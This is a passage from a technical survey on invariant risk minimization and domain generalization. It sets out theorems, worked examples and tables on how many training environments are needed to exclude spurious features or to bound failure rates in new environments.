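The number of training environments appears only in $q$, and a small increase in distance offsets the effect of adding more environments. With a million environments instead of 10, the distance at which the theorem keeps $q$ below 0.05% rises from 44 units to 59. The fraction of training data outside the balls does not grow.

Each environment's equation constrains the whole space in the linear case but adds only two balls in the nonlinear case. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore reject the idea that each environment removes a degree of freedom when the featurizer is nonlinear. More environments exclude the construction only if their balls nearly cover all the places where new data could appear.

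We can estimate how many that takes. With $\epsilon=2$, most of the data from a new environment falls inside a particular ball only if its mean is within $r=\sqrt{d_s}$ of the ball's centre, or 10 units for 100 dimensions. Suppose the possible means fill a larger ball of radius $R$, whose volume is $(R/r)^{d_s}$ times that of a ball of radius $r$. Each environment supplies two centres, so placing one within $r$ of every possible mean takes at least

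$$\tfrac12\Big(\frac{R}{r}\Big)^{d_s}$$

environments.

| Spurious dimensions | $R=1.1r$ | $R=1.5r$ | $R=2r$ | Linear threshold, equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 29 | 512 | 11 |
| 20 | 4 | 1,663 | 524,288 | 21 |
| 50 | 59 | $3.2\times10^{8}$ | $5.6\times10^{14}$ | 51 |
| 100 | 6,891 | $2.0\times10^{17}$ | $6.3\times10^{29}$ | 101 |

These lower bounds consider only volume. Balls can't fill space without overlapping, so the true numbers are higher. They are still exponential in $d_s$, since $(2R/r+1)^{d_s}$ balls are always enough. The base of the exponential depends on how widely environments can vary. If every possible mean is within $r$ of a single training mean, one environment is enough.

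Rosenfeld and colleagues expect invariance-based learning to have little advantage even with full coverage, because either ERM or training to minimize the loss in the worst training environment would then do just as well.

### Exact constraints and overlapping environments

The theorem concerns the penalized objective. The constructed predictor violates the exact IRM constraint by a tiny amount, so solving the constrained problem exactly would exclude it. But that exclusion depends entirely on the tails of the Gaussian distribution. If the spurious features in each environment had a bounded range, the balls could contain all the training data. The predictor would then satisfy the exact constraint and have the same training loss as the optimal invariant predictor, so the objective could not distinguish them. Finite datasets are always bounded, so large enough balls can contain them.

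The training environments in the construction can overlap to any degree, because the penalty is small for any arrangement of the balls. Only the new environment has to be separate from the rest. This contradicts the objection by Kamath and colleagues that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the featurizer memorize them. Ahuja and colleagues similarly argue that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only when the environments overlap substantially.

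That kind of separation is common in high dimensions. If two environments are 18 units apart in 100 dimensions, with the shift spread evenly, their distributions overlap by about 36% in each coordinate but by less than one part in $10^{18}$ jointly. Comparing the environments one feature at a time would therefore not reveal the separation.

The objection is much stronger in low dimensions. For $d_s=2$ and $\epsilon=2$, the bound on the fraction of training data outside the balls is 78%, which is too weak to support the construction. In the two-bit problem, colour has only two values and both occur in every training environment, so there is no unseen region where a model could behave differently. This is why assumptions about overlap or smoothness can restore a guarantee.

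### Which solution training finds

The theorem proves that a bad predictor with a good training score exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Even in a linear simulation with six spurious dimensions, Rosenfeld and colleagues occasionally obtained the invariant predictor from only six environments, although a spurious solution had a lower loss. They suspect that the optimizer had trouble finding the spurious solution because that solution is a single point when there are exactly $d_s$ environments.

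The ball construction is also an odd thing to learn, much like "grue" in a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. An object is "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as "green". Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give a machine-learning version in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. If the top-left pixel is red in every training image of a cat or dog, a classifier that answers correctly when the pixel is red but swaps its answers when it is yellow fits the data perfectly.

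One solution is to prefer rules that use few features. Suppose the correct rule uses at most $k$ of $n$ features and the learner considers only such rules. With enough examples, every rule that fits the training data also has low error on new data. The number of examples needed grows with $k\log n$. The guarantee requires the features used by the correct rule or the learned rule to have the same joint distribution as in training, but all other features may change arbitrarily.

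A strong preference of this kind would exclude the ball construction, which needs all $d_s$ spurious features to determine whether a point is inside a ball. It would still allow a shortcut based on one spurious feature. The guarantee doesn't cover that shortcut, because the feature it uses changes.

An argument from data compression also suggests that training is unlikely to find the balls. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models learning as a search for the shortest description of the rule and the data together, so a learner adopts a more complex rule only when its better predictions save more bits than the longer rule adds. Ten centres in 100 dimensions take 1,000 numbers to describe, or 10,000 bits at 10 bits each. If the single invariant feature has mean and variance 1, perfect prediction would save about half a bit on each example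 outside the balls, and only 4 in a million examples fall there. The total saving would not reach 10,000 bits until the training set had about five billion examples. One large ball around all the training data would have a shorter description, but the model would still need 100 spurious weights that almost never affect its training predictions.

Simplicity does not help exclude a spurious feature when that feature is the simpler one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a small two-layer neural network. Each input is a string of $d$ bits, and the label depends on whether the first two bits differ, which no linear rule can detect. The third bit is spurious and matches the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of cases, where $\lambda$ is unrelated to the penalty weight. The network trains by stochastic gradient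 descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of data.

The weights on the spurious bit grow exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most examples correctly, few errors remain from which it could learn the true rule. As $d$ grows, its accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the spurious bit matches the label and to zero on the others. This happens even with about enough data to learn the true rule if the spurious bit were absent. The proof requires $\lambda$ to shrink faster than $1/\log d$, so examples where the bit and label disagree must become very rare. For a constant $\lambda$, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but keeps the spurious feature as well. These results are for ordinary training on a single distribution, without an invariance penalty.

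The choice of optimizer also affects which feature a network learns. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks were trained to separate handwritten zeros with a red patch from ones and twos with a green patch. On test images with the colours swapped, the network trained with Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, relied more on the digits and was more accurate than the one trained with SGD. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), the better optimizer depended on the brightness of a spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better than the newer optimizer Muon because the digit was the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better because it learned both features together.

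An invariance penalty may not stop a large network from relying on spurious features. With squared loss, a network that fits every training example exactly has zero error and a zero gradient in every environment. It therefore incurs no penalty whatever features it uses, and adding environments doesn't change this as long as the network can fit them all. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) gives a related result for networks that don't fit the data exactly. If the training environments are very similar and spurious features allow a low training loss, the penalty can be small in all of them and become large only in a test environment.

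*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there is no known generic solution to the bias towards simple features. It proposes training a network repeatedly, each time blocking changes along the main directions learned in earlier rounds, and reports that this uncovers complex features even when the bias is extreme. Deciding which of these features are invariant still requires several environments or some other source of information.

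Ordinary training on several environments sometimes favours the invariant solution. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, study a model that learns an unknown matrix from random linear measurements. The matrix is the sum of an invariant part and a spurious part that changes with the environment. SGD recovers the invariant part if each batch comes from one environment and the steps are large, but it also learns the average of the spurious parts if each batch mixes the environments.

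While the weight on a single spurious direction is small, each training step multiplies it by about $1+hs_e$, where $h$ is the step size and $s_e$ is the strength of the spurious signal in that step's environment. Suppose training alternates between batches from two environments with $s_e=3$ and $s_e=-2$, the invariant signal has strength 1, and $h=0.3$. Two steps multiply the spurious weight by $1.9\times0.4=0.76$ and the invariant weight by $1.3^2=1.69$, so only the invariant weight grows. If each batch mixes the two environments equally, the spurious signal's average strength is 0.5, and two steps multiply its weight by 1.32. The spurious weight also grows with separate batches if the steps are small. At $h=0.01$, for example, two steps multiply it by $1.03\times0.98$, which is slightly more than 1.

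Two environments are enough for this effect, but the theorem, like the methods that compare covariances, requires the spurious signal to vary strongly in every spurious direction. It also requires the spurious and invariant directions to be nearly orthogonal. With Xu and colleagues' constants, a suitable step size exists only if the spurious signal in some environment is more than 1,500 times as strong as the invariant one. The mechanism may well operate under milder conditions that the theorem doesn't cover.

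## When are two environments enough, and when is no number enough?

Two training environments can be enough if all possible environments follow one smooth rule, because what holds in a few of them must hold in the rest. Without such a rule, a learner can see infinitely many environments and still keep a feature that becomes unreliable elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues prove both statements. They describe a family of environments by a setting $\theta$, such as the year or a camera's exposure, and ask when a predictor that is invariant for the training values of $\theta$ is invariant for all values.

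### Infinitely many environments can miss a change

In the two-bit problem, two numbers describe an environment: the digit noise $\alpha$ and the colour noise $\beta$, which are the rates at which each bit disagrees with the label. The counterexample is a path through these environments:

$$(\alpha,\beta)=\begin{cases}(0.1,\ 6\theta/5) & \text{if } 0<\theta\le\tfrac14,\\[2pt] \big((6\theta-1)/5,\ 0.3\big) & \text{if } \tfrac14<\theta<1.\end{cases}$$

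Suppose the training data include every environment with $\theta$ below 1/4. The colour noise then ranges from 0 to 30%, while the digit noise stays at 10%. The digit looks invariant, and IRM learns to output 0.8 times the digit bit, with a squared loss of 0.18. The digit noise starts to rise beyond $\theta=1/4$, and the digit almost always disagrees with the label near $\theta=1$. The loss there approaches 1.62, more than three times the loss of a model that always outputs zero.

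More environments from the first part of the path cannot help, because the learner already has all of them. A single environment from the second part would expose the problem, because the best multiplier for the digit there would no longer be 0.8.

### Analytic families

This path is continuous, but it has a corner at $\theta=1/4$. Kamath and colleagues get a positive result by requiring the family to be analytic. A function is analytic if it equals a convergent power series around every point, as polynomials, exponentials and sine waves do. The series at one point determines the function nearby, which determines the series at neighbouring points, and so on across any connected range. An analytic function that is zero on an interval is therefore zero everywhere, and any other analytic function is zero only on a set of measure zero.

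The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, that $\theta$ ranges over a connected open set, and that the probability of each input-label pair is analytic in $\theta$. Under these assumptions, for almost every choice of two or more training environments, any predictor that satisfies the full IRM constraint in those environments also satisfies it throughout the family.

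The proof is short. When there are finitely many inputs, all a featurizer can do is sort them into groups. The average label in a group $S$ is a ratio $n_S(\theta)/d_S(\theta)$ of two analytic functions, and it is the same in two environments only if

$$n_S(\theta_1)\,d_S(\theta_2)-n_S(\theta_2)\,d_S(\theta_1)=0.$$

If the average varies anywhere in the family, the left-hand side is an analytic function that is not identically zero, so almost no pair of environments satisfies the equation. There are finitely many groups (15 in the two-bit problem), so almost every pair reveals all the unstable ones.

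The Gaussian latent model is also analytic in its means, yet it needs more than $d_s$ environments because its inputs are continuous. With finitely many inputs, the groups are fixed before anyone draws the environments, so a coincidence is very unlikely. With continuous inputs, the learner can choose a direction to fit the environments after seeing them, as IRM did with $(1,2)/\sqrt5$. For infinite input spaces, Kamath and colleagues prove their result only when the training values of $\theta$ have positive measure, which requires infinitely many environments. They left open whether a finite number could be enough. The Gaussian lower bound shows that two are not enough in general.

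Even with finitely many inputs, the theorem has little bearing on real datasets. Twenty binary features give about a million possible inputs and $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways to choose a group. Among so many groups, some unstable ones will have almost the same average label in any two environments, and the difference will be too small to detect in any realistic sample. The distance between environments therefore matters a great deal. Zhou and colleagues simulated 20 observed features, four of them invariant, in four environments. When they raised the separation $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of invariant features their method found rose from 20% to 100%.

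### The relaxed constraint accepts too much

The two-environment theorem applies to the full IRM constraint. Kamath and colleagues show that, with any number of environments, a predictor that uses colour can satisfy the relaxed constraint behind IRMv1, which tests only the effect of rescaling.

In one example, the digit noise is 10%, and the colour noise is 20% and 25% in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment.

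| Predictor | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Loss at 20% | Loss at 25% | Loss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Relaxed IRM | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The relaxed method's reliance on colour makes its test loss more than twice that of full IRM.

A calculation by Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, explains why. Let $a=1-2\alpha$ and $b_e=1-2\beta_e$. A predictor $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$ passes the rescaling check in environment $e$ if

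$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2ab_e\,w_1w_2=a\,w_1+b_e\,w_2.$$

Both sides are linear in $b_e$, so a predictor that passes at two levels of colour noise passes at every level. Subtracting the equation for one environment from that for another leaves $2a\,w_1w_2=w_2$. One possibility is $w_2=0$, which gives the digit predictor and the zero predictor. The other is

$$w_1=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

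With $a=0.8$, these weights are 0.625 and ±0.331. They pass the check in every environment in the family, so adding more environments from it cannot exclude them. The choice between them and the digit predictor depends only on the training loss, which is lower for the positive colour weight whenever the average colour noise is below about 0.28. Adding any number of environments with colour noise below that level would not change this choice. A larger penalty weight doesn't help either, because it moves the solution from the ERM solution towards the relaxed one.

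The extra solutions exist only if the digit noise is below about 14.6% or above 85.4%. The original benchmark has 25% noise, so it avoids them. With logistic loss, the lower limit is about 7.7%. The check therefore fails where it would be most useful, when the invariant feature is highly predictive.

The harm in this example is only to the model's confidence. All three predictors choose the sign that the digit indicates, so their decisions are right 90% of the time even when colour reverses. In neural networks trained on coloured digits with these noise levels, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 did noticeably worse in some versions where the network processed digit and colour separately.

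### Inputs outside the training range

Linear regression can work on inputs far from the training data, because a linear function's values on any small region determine it everywhere. In classification, a label shows only which side of a boundary an input is on. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can make linear classification of distant inputs impossible for every algorithm.

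In Ahuja and colleagues' model, the label depends on which side of a fixed hyperplane the invariant features lie, and noise flips it with probability $q$. Unlike in the Gaussian latent model, the spurious features carry no further information about the label once the invariant features are known. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets labelled by people have this property, because people labelling a photo of an animal look at the animal and ignore the background.

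Suppose the invariant features in training are bounded and leave a gap around the hyperplane, as when every animal in the photographs is a clear case. Then no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the best possible error, $q$, in every new environment. Many boundaries fit through the gap, and the training data don't determine which one is right. If a new environment contains animals from the region where two of these boundaries disagree, an algorithm that chose the wrong one makes extra errors. More training environments do not help if they leave the same gap.

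A guarantee therefore requires support overlap, which means that every value of the invariant features in a new environment has occurred in some training environment. If every combination of invariant and spurious features in the new environment has also occurred in training, ERM and IRM both succeed, even if their classifiers use spurious features, but both can fail if the spurious features can take new values.

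A two-feature example shows how. The invariant feature is 0 or 1 and equals the label. The spurious feature is also 0 or 1, and agrees with the label at a rate that varies between environments. Consider a classifier that predicts 1 when

$$x_{\text{inv}}+0.9\,x_{\text{spu}}>0.95.$$

The classifier gets all four combinations right, so its error is zero in every training environment, whatever the agreement rate. Zero error is optimal, so the classifier also satisfies the IRM constraint for classification error. Even infinitely many environments of this kind would not exclude it. But if the spurious feature takes the value 2 in a new environment, the classifier predicts 1 for every input.

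Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, state a similar condition for nonlinear models. If the training environments together cover every combination of causal and spurious features, a predictor that is optimal in all of them is optimal everywhere. The condition sets no minimum number of environments, since a single one could contain every combination, and no number is enough if a combination such as a cow on a beach is missing from all of them. Vuong and colleagues add that such conditions cannot be verified with few training environments.

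### What the information bottleneck repairs

Ahuja and colleagues deal with new spurious values by adding an information bottleneck, which is a preference for simple outputs. Their method considers only predictors that satisfy the IRM constraint and have low enough training loss, and selects the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of unpredictability.

In the two-feature example, the score $x_{\text{inv}}$ takes two equally likely values, so its entropy is 0.69. The score $x_{\text{inv}}+0.9\,x_{\text{spu}}$ takes four values, and its entropy is 1.02 if the features agree 90% of the time. Both scores classify the training data perfectly, so the bottleneck selects the one with lower entropy, $x_{\text{inv}}$, which leaves out the spurious feature.

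The theorem assumes that the invariant features are separable and overlap in support, and that the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded, continuous noise with mean zero. Under these assumptions, using a spurious feature adds noise to the output and raises its entropy, so the bottleneck works with any number of environments, even without the invariance constraint.

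Adding the bottleneck does not reduce the number of environments needed when spurious features carry extra information about the target. For linear regression of that kind, the combined method still needs more than $2d$ environments in general position, where $d$ is the input dimension, and the bottleneck alone fails. In one of Ahuja and colleagues' examples, the label depends on whether two random bits differ, with some noise, and a single spurious bit matches the label more closely than that rule does. The bottleneck selects the spurious bit because it is both simpler and more accurate in training, and only comparing environments can rule it out.

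Entropy is hard to optimize, so the practical version penalizes the variance of the output instead. The penalty also speeds up training. In the two-feature example, gradient descent eventually removes the spurious weight without any penalty, but slowly. In one calculation, when the penalized method has reduced the spurious weight to 0.1% of the invariant weight, the figure for ordinary training is still at least 9%.

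### Recovering the hidden variables

Nonlinear methods can work with a finite number of environments if they first recover all the hidden variables and then choose which to use. The ball construction does not solve this recovery problem, because a model of the full input distribution has to account for the spurious features everywhere.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, assume that the input is a one-to-one nonlinear function of the hidden variables, plus noise. They also assume that, given the label and the environment, the hidden variables follow an exponential-family distribution:

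$$p(z\mid y,e)=\frac{Q(z)}{Z(y,e)}\exp\!\big(T(z)^\top\lambda(y,e)\big).$$

The functions in $T$ are fixed, and only their weights $\lambda$ depend on the label and environment. For a normal distribution, $T$ contains each variable and its square, plus the products of correlated variables. The theorem requires at least two functions per variable and allows a neural network to represent dependence between variables.

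If $T$ has $k$ components, the method needs $k+1$ combinations of label and environment whose weights differ in independent ways. It then recovers the hidden variables up to relabelling and a separate transformation of each. Next, it tests pairs of variables to look for the causes of the target, since two causes become more dependent once the target is known. Finally, it trains a predictor on those causes alone.

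With 10 invariant and 100 spurious features, $k$ is at least 220, so the method needs at least 221 combinations. That requires at least 111 environments if there are two classes, or 23 if there are ten. A continuous target has unlimited values, so a single environment might be enough. These counts all depend on the exponential-family assumption, which nobody can check directly because the variables are hidden.

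The experiments are less convincing than the theorem. In one, Lu and colleagues trained on two environments where the input was a nonlinear mixture of one cause and one spurious variable. In a third environment, where the spurious variable was far noisier, their method had a mean squared error of 28, compared with 150 for IRM and 221 for ERM. But the target had mean zero and variance 1, so always predicting zero would have had an error of about 1.

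### Newer counts for hidden and observed variables

Researchers now study this problem as causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden variables and the causal links between them. This goal goes beyond excluding spurious features, so it requires many environments under general nonlinear mixing.

Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, allow any smooth invertible mixing and environments that change several variables at once. Let $n$ be the number of hidden variables and $m$ the number of pairs that remain dependent when all the others are known. One of their conditions requires $2n+m+1$ sufficiently different environments, and a second requires more to determine the direction of the causal links. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) divides the hidden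 variables into an invariant group and a changing group. If $d_s$ variables change, its theorem uses a reference environment and two others for each of them, or $2d_s+1$ in total.

The number of environments needed falls sharply if the mixing and the causal links are linear and each environment holds several hidden variables constant. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove that about $\log d$ such environments are enough for $d$ hidden variables, even when nobody knows which variables each environment affects. For every two variables, some environment must hold the first constant but not the second, and another must do the reverse. One environment must also have no interventions, and the model includes two noise levels for each environment.

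That condition lets us calculate exactly how many environments are enough. Each variable has a list of the interventions that fix it, and no list may contain another. Eight interventions allow at most 70 such lists and nine allow 126, so nine interventions and one ordinary environment are enough for 110 variables. If each intervention fixed only one variable, the number of interventions would have to grow in proportion to the number of variables, $d$. Biologists can fix several variables at once by disabling several genes, but differences between hospitals do not fix variables in this way.

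Three environments can be enough to identify an entire nonlinear causal graph when there are no hidden variables. In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) assume that the graph has no cycles and that the observed variables are an invertible function of independent noise terms. Their method measures how the logarithm of the probability density changes with each variable, then subtracts the result in one environment from the result in another, which cancels a term that depends only on the causal mechanisms. For a variable that affects no others, dividing one such difference by a second cancels the remaining mechanism term and leaves a quantity that depends only on that variable's own noise. The method finds this variable, removes it and repeats. The division needs two differences, so the method needs one base environment and two others.

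The environments must also change the noise of every variable, including the target, but invariant causal prediction does not allow the target's noise to change. Montagna and Locatello show that, for models with finitely many parameters and an analytic mechanism, violations of one of their other conditions have measure zero, much as in Kamath and colleagues' theorem. If cycles are allowed, the number of environments needed grows with the number of variables.

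*On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) found that two environments are enough to identify the causal graph when the noise is Gaussian. It explains that a graph can need so few because it depends only on which variables affect which, whereas recovering the noise terms requires the whole function.

The table applies these results to 10 invariant and 100 spurious features.

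| Source | Main assumptions | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Exponential-family hidden variables, two classes | At least 111 |
| *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* | Smooth invertible mixing, invariant and changing groups | 201 |
| Ng and colleagues, first condition only | Smooth invertible mixing, hidden variables linked in a chain | 330 |
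| Ng and colleagues, first condition only | As above, but every pair dependent | 6,216 |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear mixing, environments that fix many variables | 10, each at two noise levels |
| Montagna and Locatello | All variables observed, no cycles | 3 |

Most of these numbers assume that each environment's distribution is known exactly, though Lee and colleagues also give guarantees for finite samples. Montagna and Locatello tested their method on simulated data with three environments of 3,000 observations each. The estimated causal order was incompatible with about 10% of the true links for three variables and about 30% for 20 variables.

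## How many randomly drawn environments give confidence about new ones?

If a model fixed in advance passes in 300 randomly drawn environments, we can be 95% confident that it fails in at most about 1% of new ones. This count doesn't depend on the number of spurious dimensions, the form of the model or how the environments differ, because the requirement is weaker than in the earlier theorems. The model has to do well in most new environments rather than every conceivable one, and the tested and new environments are independent draws from one fixed distribution, such as hospitals picked at random from a national register.

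### A model fixed in advance

Say that a model passes in an environment if its error there is below some threshold, such as 10%. If it fails in a fraction $\gamma$ of all environments, it passes in $E$ random ones with probability $(1-\gamma)^E$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$\gamma=1-0.05^{1/E}\approx\frac{3}{E}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% after 30 passes with no failures, and about 1% after 300. If the model fails once in $E$ environments, the limit rises to about $4.7/E$.

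The rule requires environments that played no part in choosing the model. Suppose IRM is trained in the Gaussian latent model on 50 environments with 100 spurious dimensions, equal variances and balanced classes, and each spurious mean is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. IRM then finds a predictor that beats the optimal invariant predictor in all 50 environments. If this predictor had been fixed in advance, the rule would imply that it does worse than the invariant predictor in at most about 6% of new environments. But its spurious direction was fitted to those 50, and is as likely to be wrong as right in a new environment, so it does worse in at least half of new environments.

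Choosing a model after seeing the results requires more environments than testing one chosen beforehand, and the increase is easiest to calculate for a finite list of models. Testing one model that fails in 10% of environments takes 29 random environments for 95% confidence. But if a million such models fail independently of one another, about 47,000 of them will pass in all 29. It takes 160 environments to be 95% confident that none of the million passes by luck. In general, testing $N$ models at this confidence takes about $(\ln N+3)/\gamma$ environments, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of environments in which each model fails.

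Most model classes are infinite, so the theory counts the different patterns of labels a class can produce. The standard measure is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that the models in a class can label in every possible way. Lines in a plane can label three points in all eight ways if the points aren't on one line, but they can't label any four points in all 16 ways, so their VC dimension is 3. For linear classifiers with $D$ features, it is $D+1$. In ordinary learning from one distribution, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension, apart from logarithmic factors.

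### From average error to error in most environments

Treating environments as random draws goes back to Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott in 2011. In their motivating problem, each patient was an environment, the examples were that patient's blood cells, and a label could record whether a cell was a lymphocyte. The goal was a low average error over new patients. Wang, Bai and colleagues still work with averages in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026). They limit how far each environment's distribution may be from the average distribution because they consider the unrestricted problem infeasible.

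An average can hide complete failures. As Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out, an average error of 25% could mean no errors in three quarters of the environments and nothing but errors in the rest. They therefore ask for a model $h$ that satisfies

$$P_e\big(\mathrm{err}_e(h)>\tau\big)\le\gamma,$$

where $\mathrm{err}_e(h)$ is its error rate in a random environment $e$ and $\tau$ is the highest acceptable error. The learner has to achieve this with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of training environments. The only assumption linking the environments is that some model in the class has an error of at most $\tau-\alpha$ in all of them, where $\alpha$ is a margin. The goal does not mention features. A model may rely on spurious ones as long as its error stays below $\tau$ in most environments.

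### The domain shattering dimension

The number of environments needed depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension. A class of models shatters a set of environments if, for every way of dividing the set in two, some model has error below $\tau-\alpha$ in every environment of the first part and above $\tau$ in every environment of the second. The dimension, written $G$ here, is the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

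The two-bit problem gives a small example with four rules and two environments. With $\tau=35\%$ and $\alpha=5\%$, a rule passes if its error is below 30% and fails if its error is above 35%.

| Rule | Colour wrong 10% of the time | Colour wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the digit | 25%, passes | 25%, passes |
| Follow the colour | 10%, passes | 90%, fails |
| Do the opposite of the colour | 90%, fails | 10%, passes |
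| Do the opposite of the digit | 75%, fails | 75%, fails |

All four patterns occur, so the rules shatter the two environments. Shattering three would take eight rules, so $G=2$. If colour were wrong between 10% and 20% of the time in every environment, no rule would pass in one environment and fail in another, and $G$ would be 1. More generally, however complex the models are, $G$ is at most 1 if no model's error differs by more than $\alpha$ between any two environments.

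Dwork and colleagues train by a min-max rule, which estimates every model's error in each training environment and picks the model whose highest error is lowest. Ordinary ERM can fail at this task. Suppose one model has an error of 30% in every environment, and another has no errors in half the environments and 50% in the other half. ERM picks the second because its average error is 25%, but its error exceeds $\tau=35\%$ in half the environments. The min-max rule picks the first because its highest error is 30%, compared with 50% for the second.

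With $E$ random environments, the min-max rule's failure rate is at most of order

$$\frac{G\log^2E+\log(1/\delta)}{E},$$

provided the best model beats $\tau-\alpha$ by twice the accuracy of the error estimates. In the proof, each model becomes a classifier of environments, with the answers "pass", "fail" and, for errors within the margin, "undecided". $G$ is the VC dimension of these classifiers, so the argument runs much as it does for ordinary examples.

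The lower bound has the same form without the factor $\log^2E$. The proof uses a hard case in which most draws produce an environment where every model is right, so the learner learns nothing. The remaining probability is spread over $G$ informative environments, each with two possible versions, and no single model can handle both. A learner that has not seen an informative environment can only guess which version applies. For failure rates $\gamma$ below 1/8, the proof shows that a learner needs at least $G/(16\gamma)$ environments, or 625 for $G=100$ and a failure rate of 1%.

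The two bounds don't quite match, because the lower one uses a slightly stricter error threshold and sometimes adds a few environments to the family. A bigger practical problem is that $G$, like the VC dimension, is generally hard to compute.

### How the count depends on the models and the margin

A bound on $G$ is available without knowing anything about the environments. Dwork and colleagues prove that for a class with VC dimension $d$,

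$$G=O\big(d\log(1/\alpha)\big),$$

and that some classes and families of environments reach this limit, up to a constant factor. Any class that can be learned from one distribution can therefore also be learned across random environments.

The upper limit comes from counting labelings. Shattering $G$ environments requires $2^G$ models, and any two of them must differ in error by more than $\alpha$ in at least one environment. A sample of order $G/\alpha^2$ points per environment preserves these differences, so each model must label the combined sample differently. A class with VC dimension $d$ can label $n$ points in at most about $(n/d)^d$ ways, so $G$ is at most of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$.

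Rules with a single cut-off, which predict 1 when a measurement is above it, show that the logarithm cannot be removed. This class has VC dimension 1. As the cut-off moves, the error in one environment can rise and fall many times, crossing $\tau$ each time. Each crossing must change the error by more than $\alpha$, so only about $1/\alpha$ crossings are possible. Shattering $k$ environments can take up to about $2^k$ crossings, so $k$ is roughly $\log_2(1/\alpha)$. The construction by Dwork and colleagues shatters four environments with a margin of 1% and seven with a margin of 0.1%.

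Without a margin, the count can be infinite. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) studies models that output a set of possible labels, such as several diagnoses. A model passes in an environment if, for every label, the set usually includes that label when it is the true one. With two or more features, linear models of this kind can shatter any number of environments. If the features are Gaussian for each label and environments change only the means and the overall scale of each label's covariance matrix, the count is finite and grows in proportion to the number of features.

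### Random interventions in linear causal models

A model can have low error in new environments even if a feature's relation to the target changes there. In *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2023) prove a guarantee for the invariance of this relation. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees that hold with high probability over the sample and for most new cases.

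Their environments are random interventions on a linear causal system with $p$ variables besides the target. An intervention may change anything except how the target depends on its direct causes. A representation is approximately invariant if it meets the IRM constraint with some slack, measured by the gradient of the loss. With enough random training interventions, every representation that is approximately invariant in training remains so in all but a fraction $\gamma$ of new interventions. The table shows the leading term of the number of training environments that is sufficient, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

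| Interventions | Sufficient number | Example with $\gamma=10\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| Set the values of $k$ fixed variables | $k^4/\gamma$ | 810 for $k=3$ |
| Change the causal weights into $k$ fixed variables, each with at most $r$ causes | $r^{4k}/\gamma$ | 40,960 for $k=3$, $r=2$ |
| Any, with the variables observed directly | $p^4/\gamma$ | 100,000 for $p=10$ |
| Any, with linear mixtures of the variables observed | $p^8/\gamma$ | 1 billion for $p=10$ |

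The fourth power comes from the invariance test. When the representation only rescales or drops variables, it has $p$ adjustable numbers, and the squared gradient is a polynomial of degree four in them. Such a polynomial has about $p^4$ terms, so the test acts like a linear classifier with that many features. A full matrix has $p^2$ adjustable numbers, which gives $p^8$. These are upper bounds, and the true requirements may be far lower.

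The theorem does not need to assume non-degeneracy. Suppose one variable affects another along two paths whose effects cancel exactly in every training environment. The learner may then accept a representation that is invariant only because of the cancellation. A worst-case theorem has to exclude such coincidences by assumption, but when environments are drawn at random, a coincidence that has held in many of them will probably hold in most future ones.

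### More environments or more data in each

The min-max rule requires accurate error estimates in every training environment, so the labelled data it needs grows with the number of environments. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, show that a learner can avoid this growth if its model may fail in a small fraction of the environments, but not if the model must pass in all of them.

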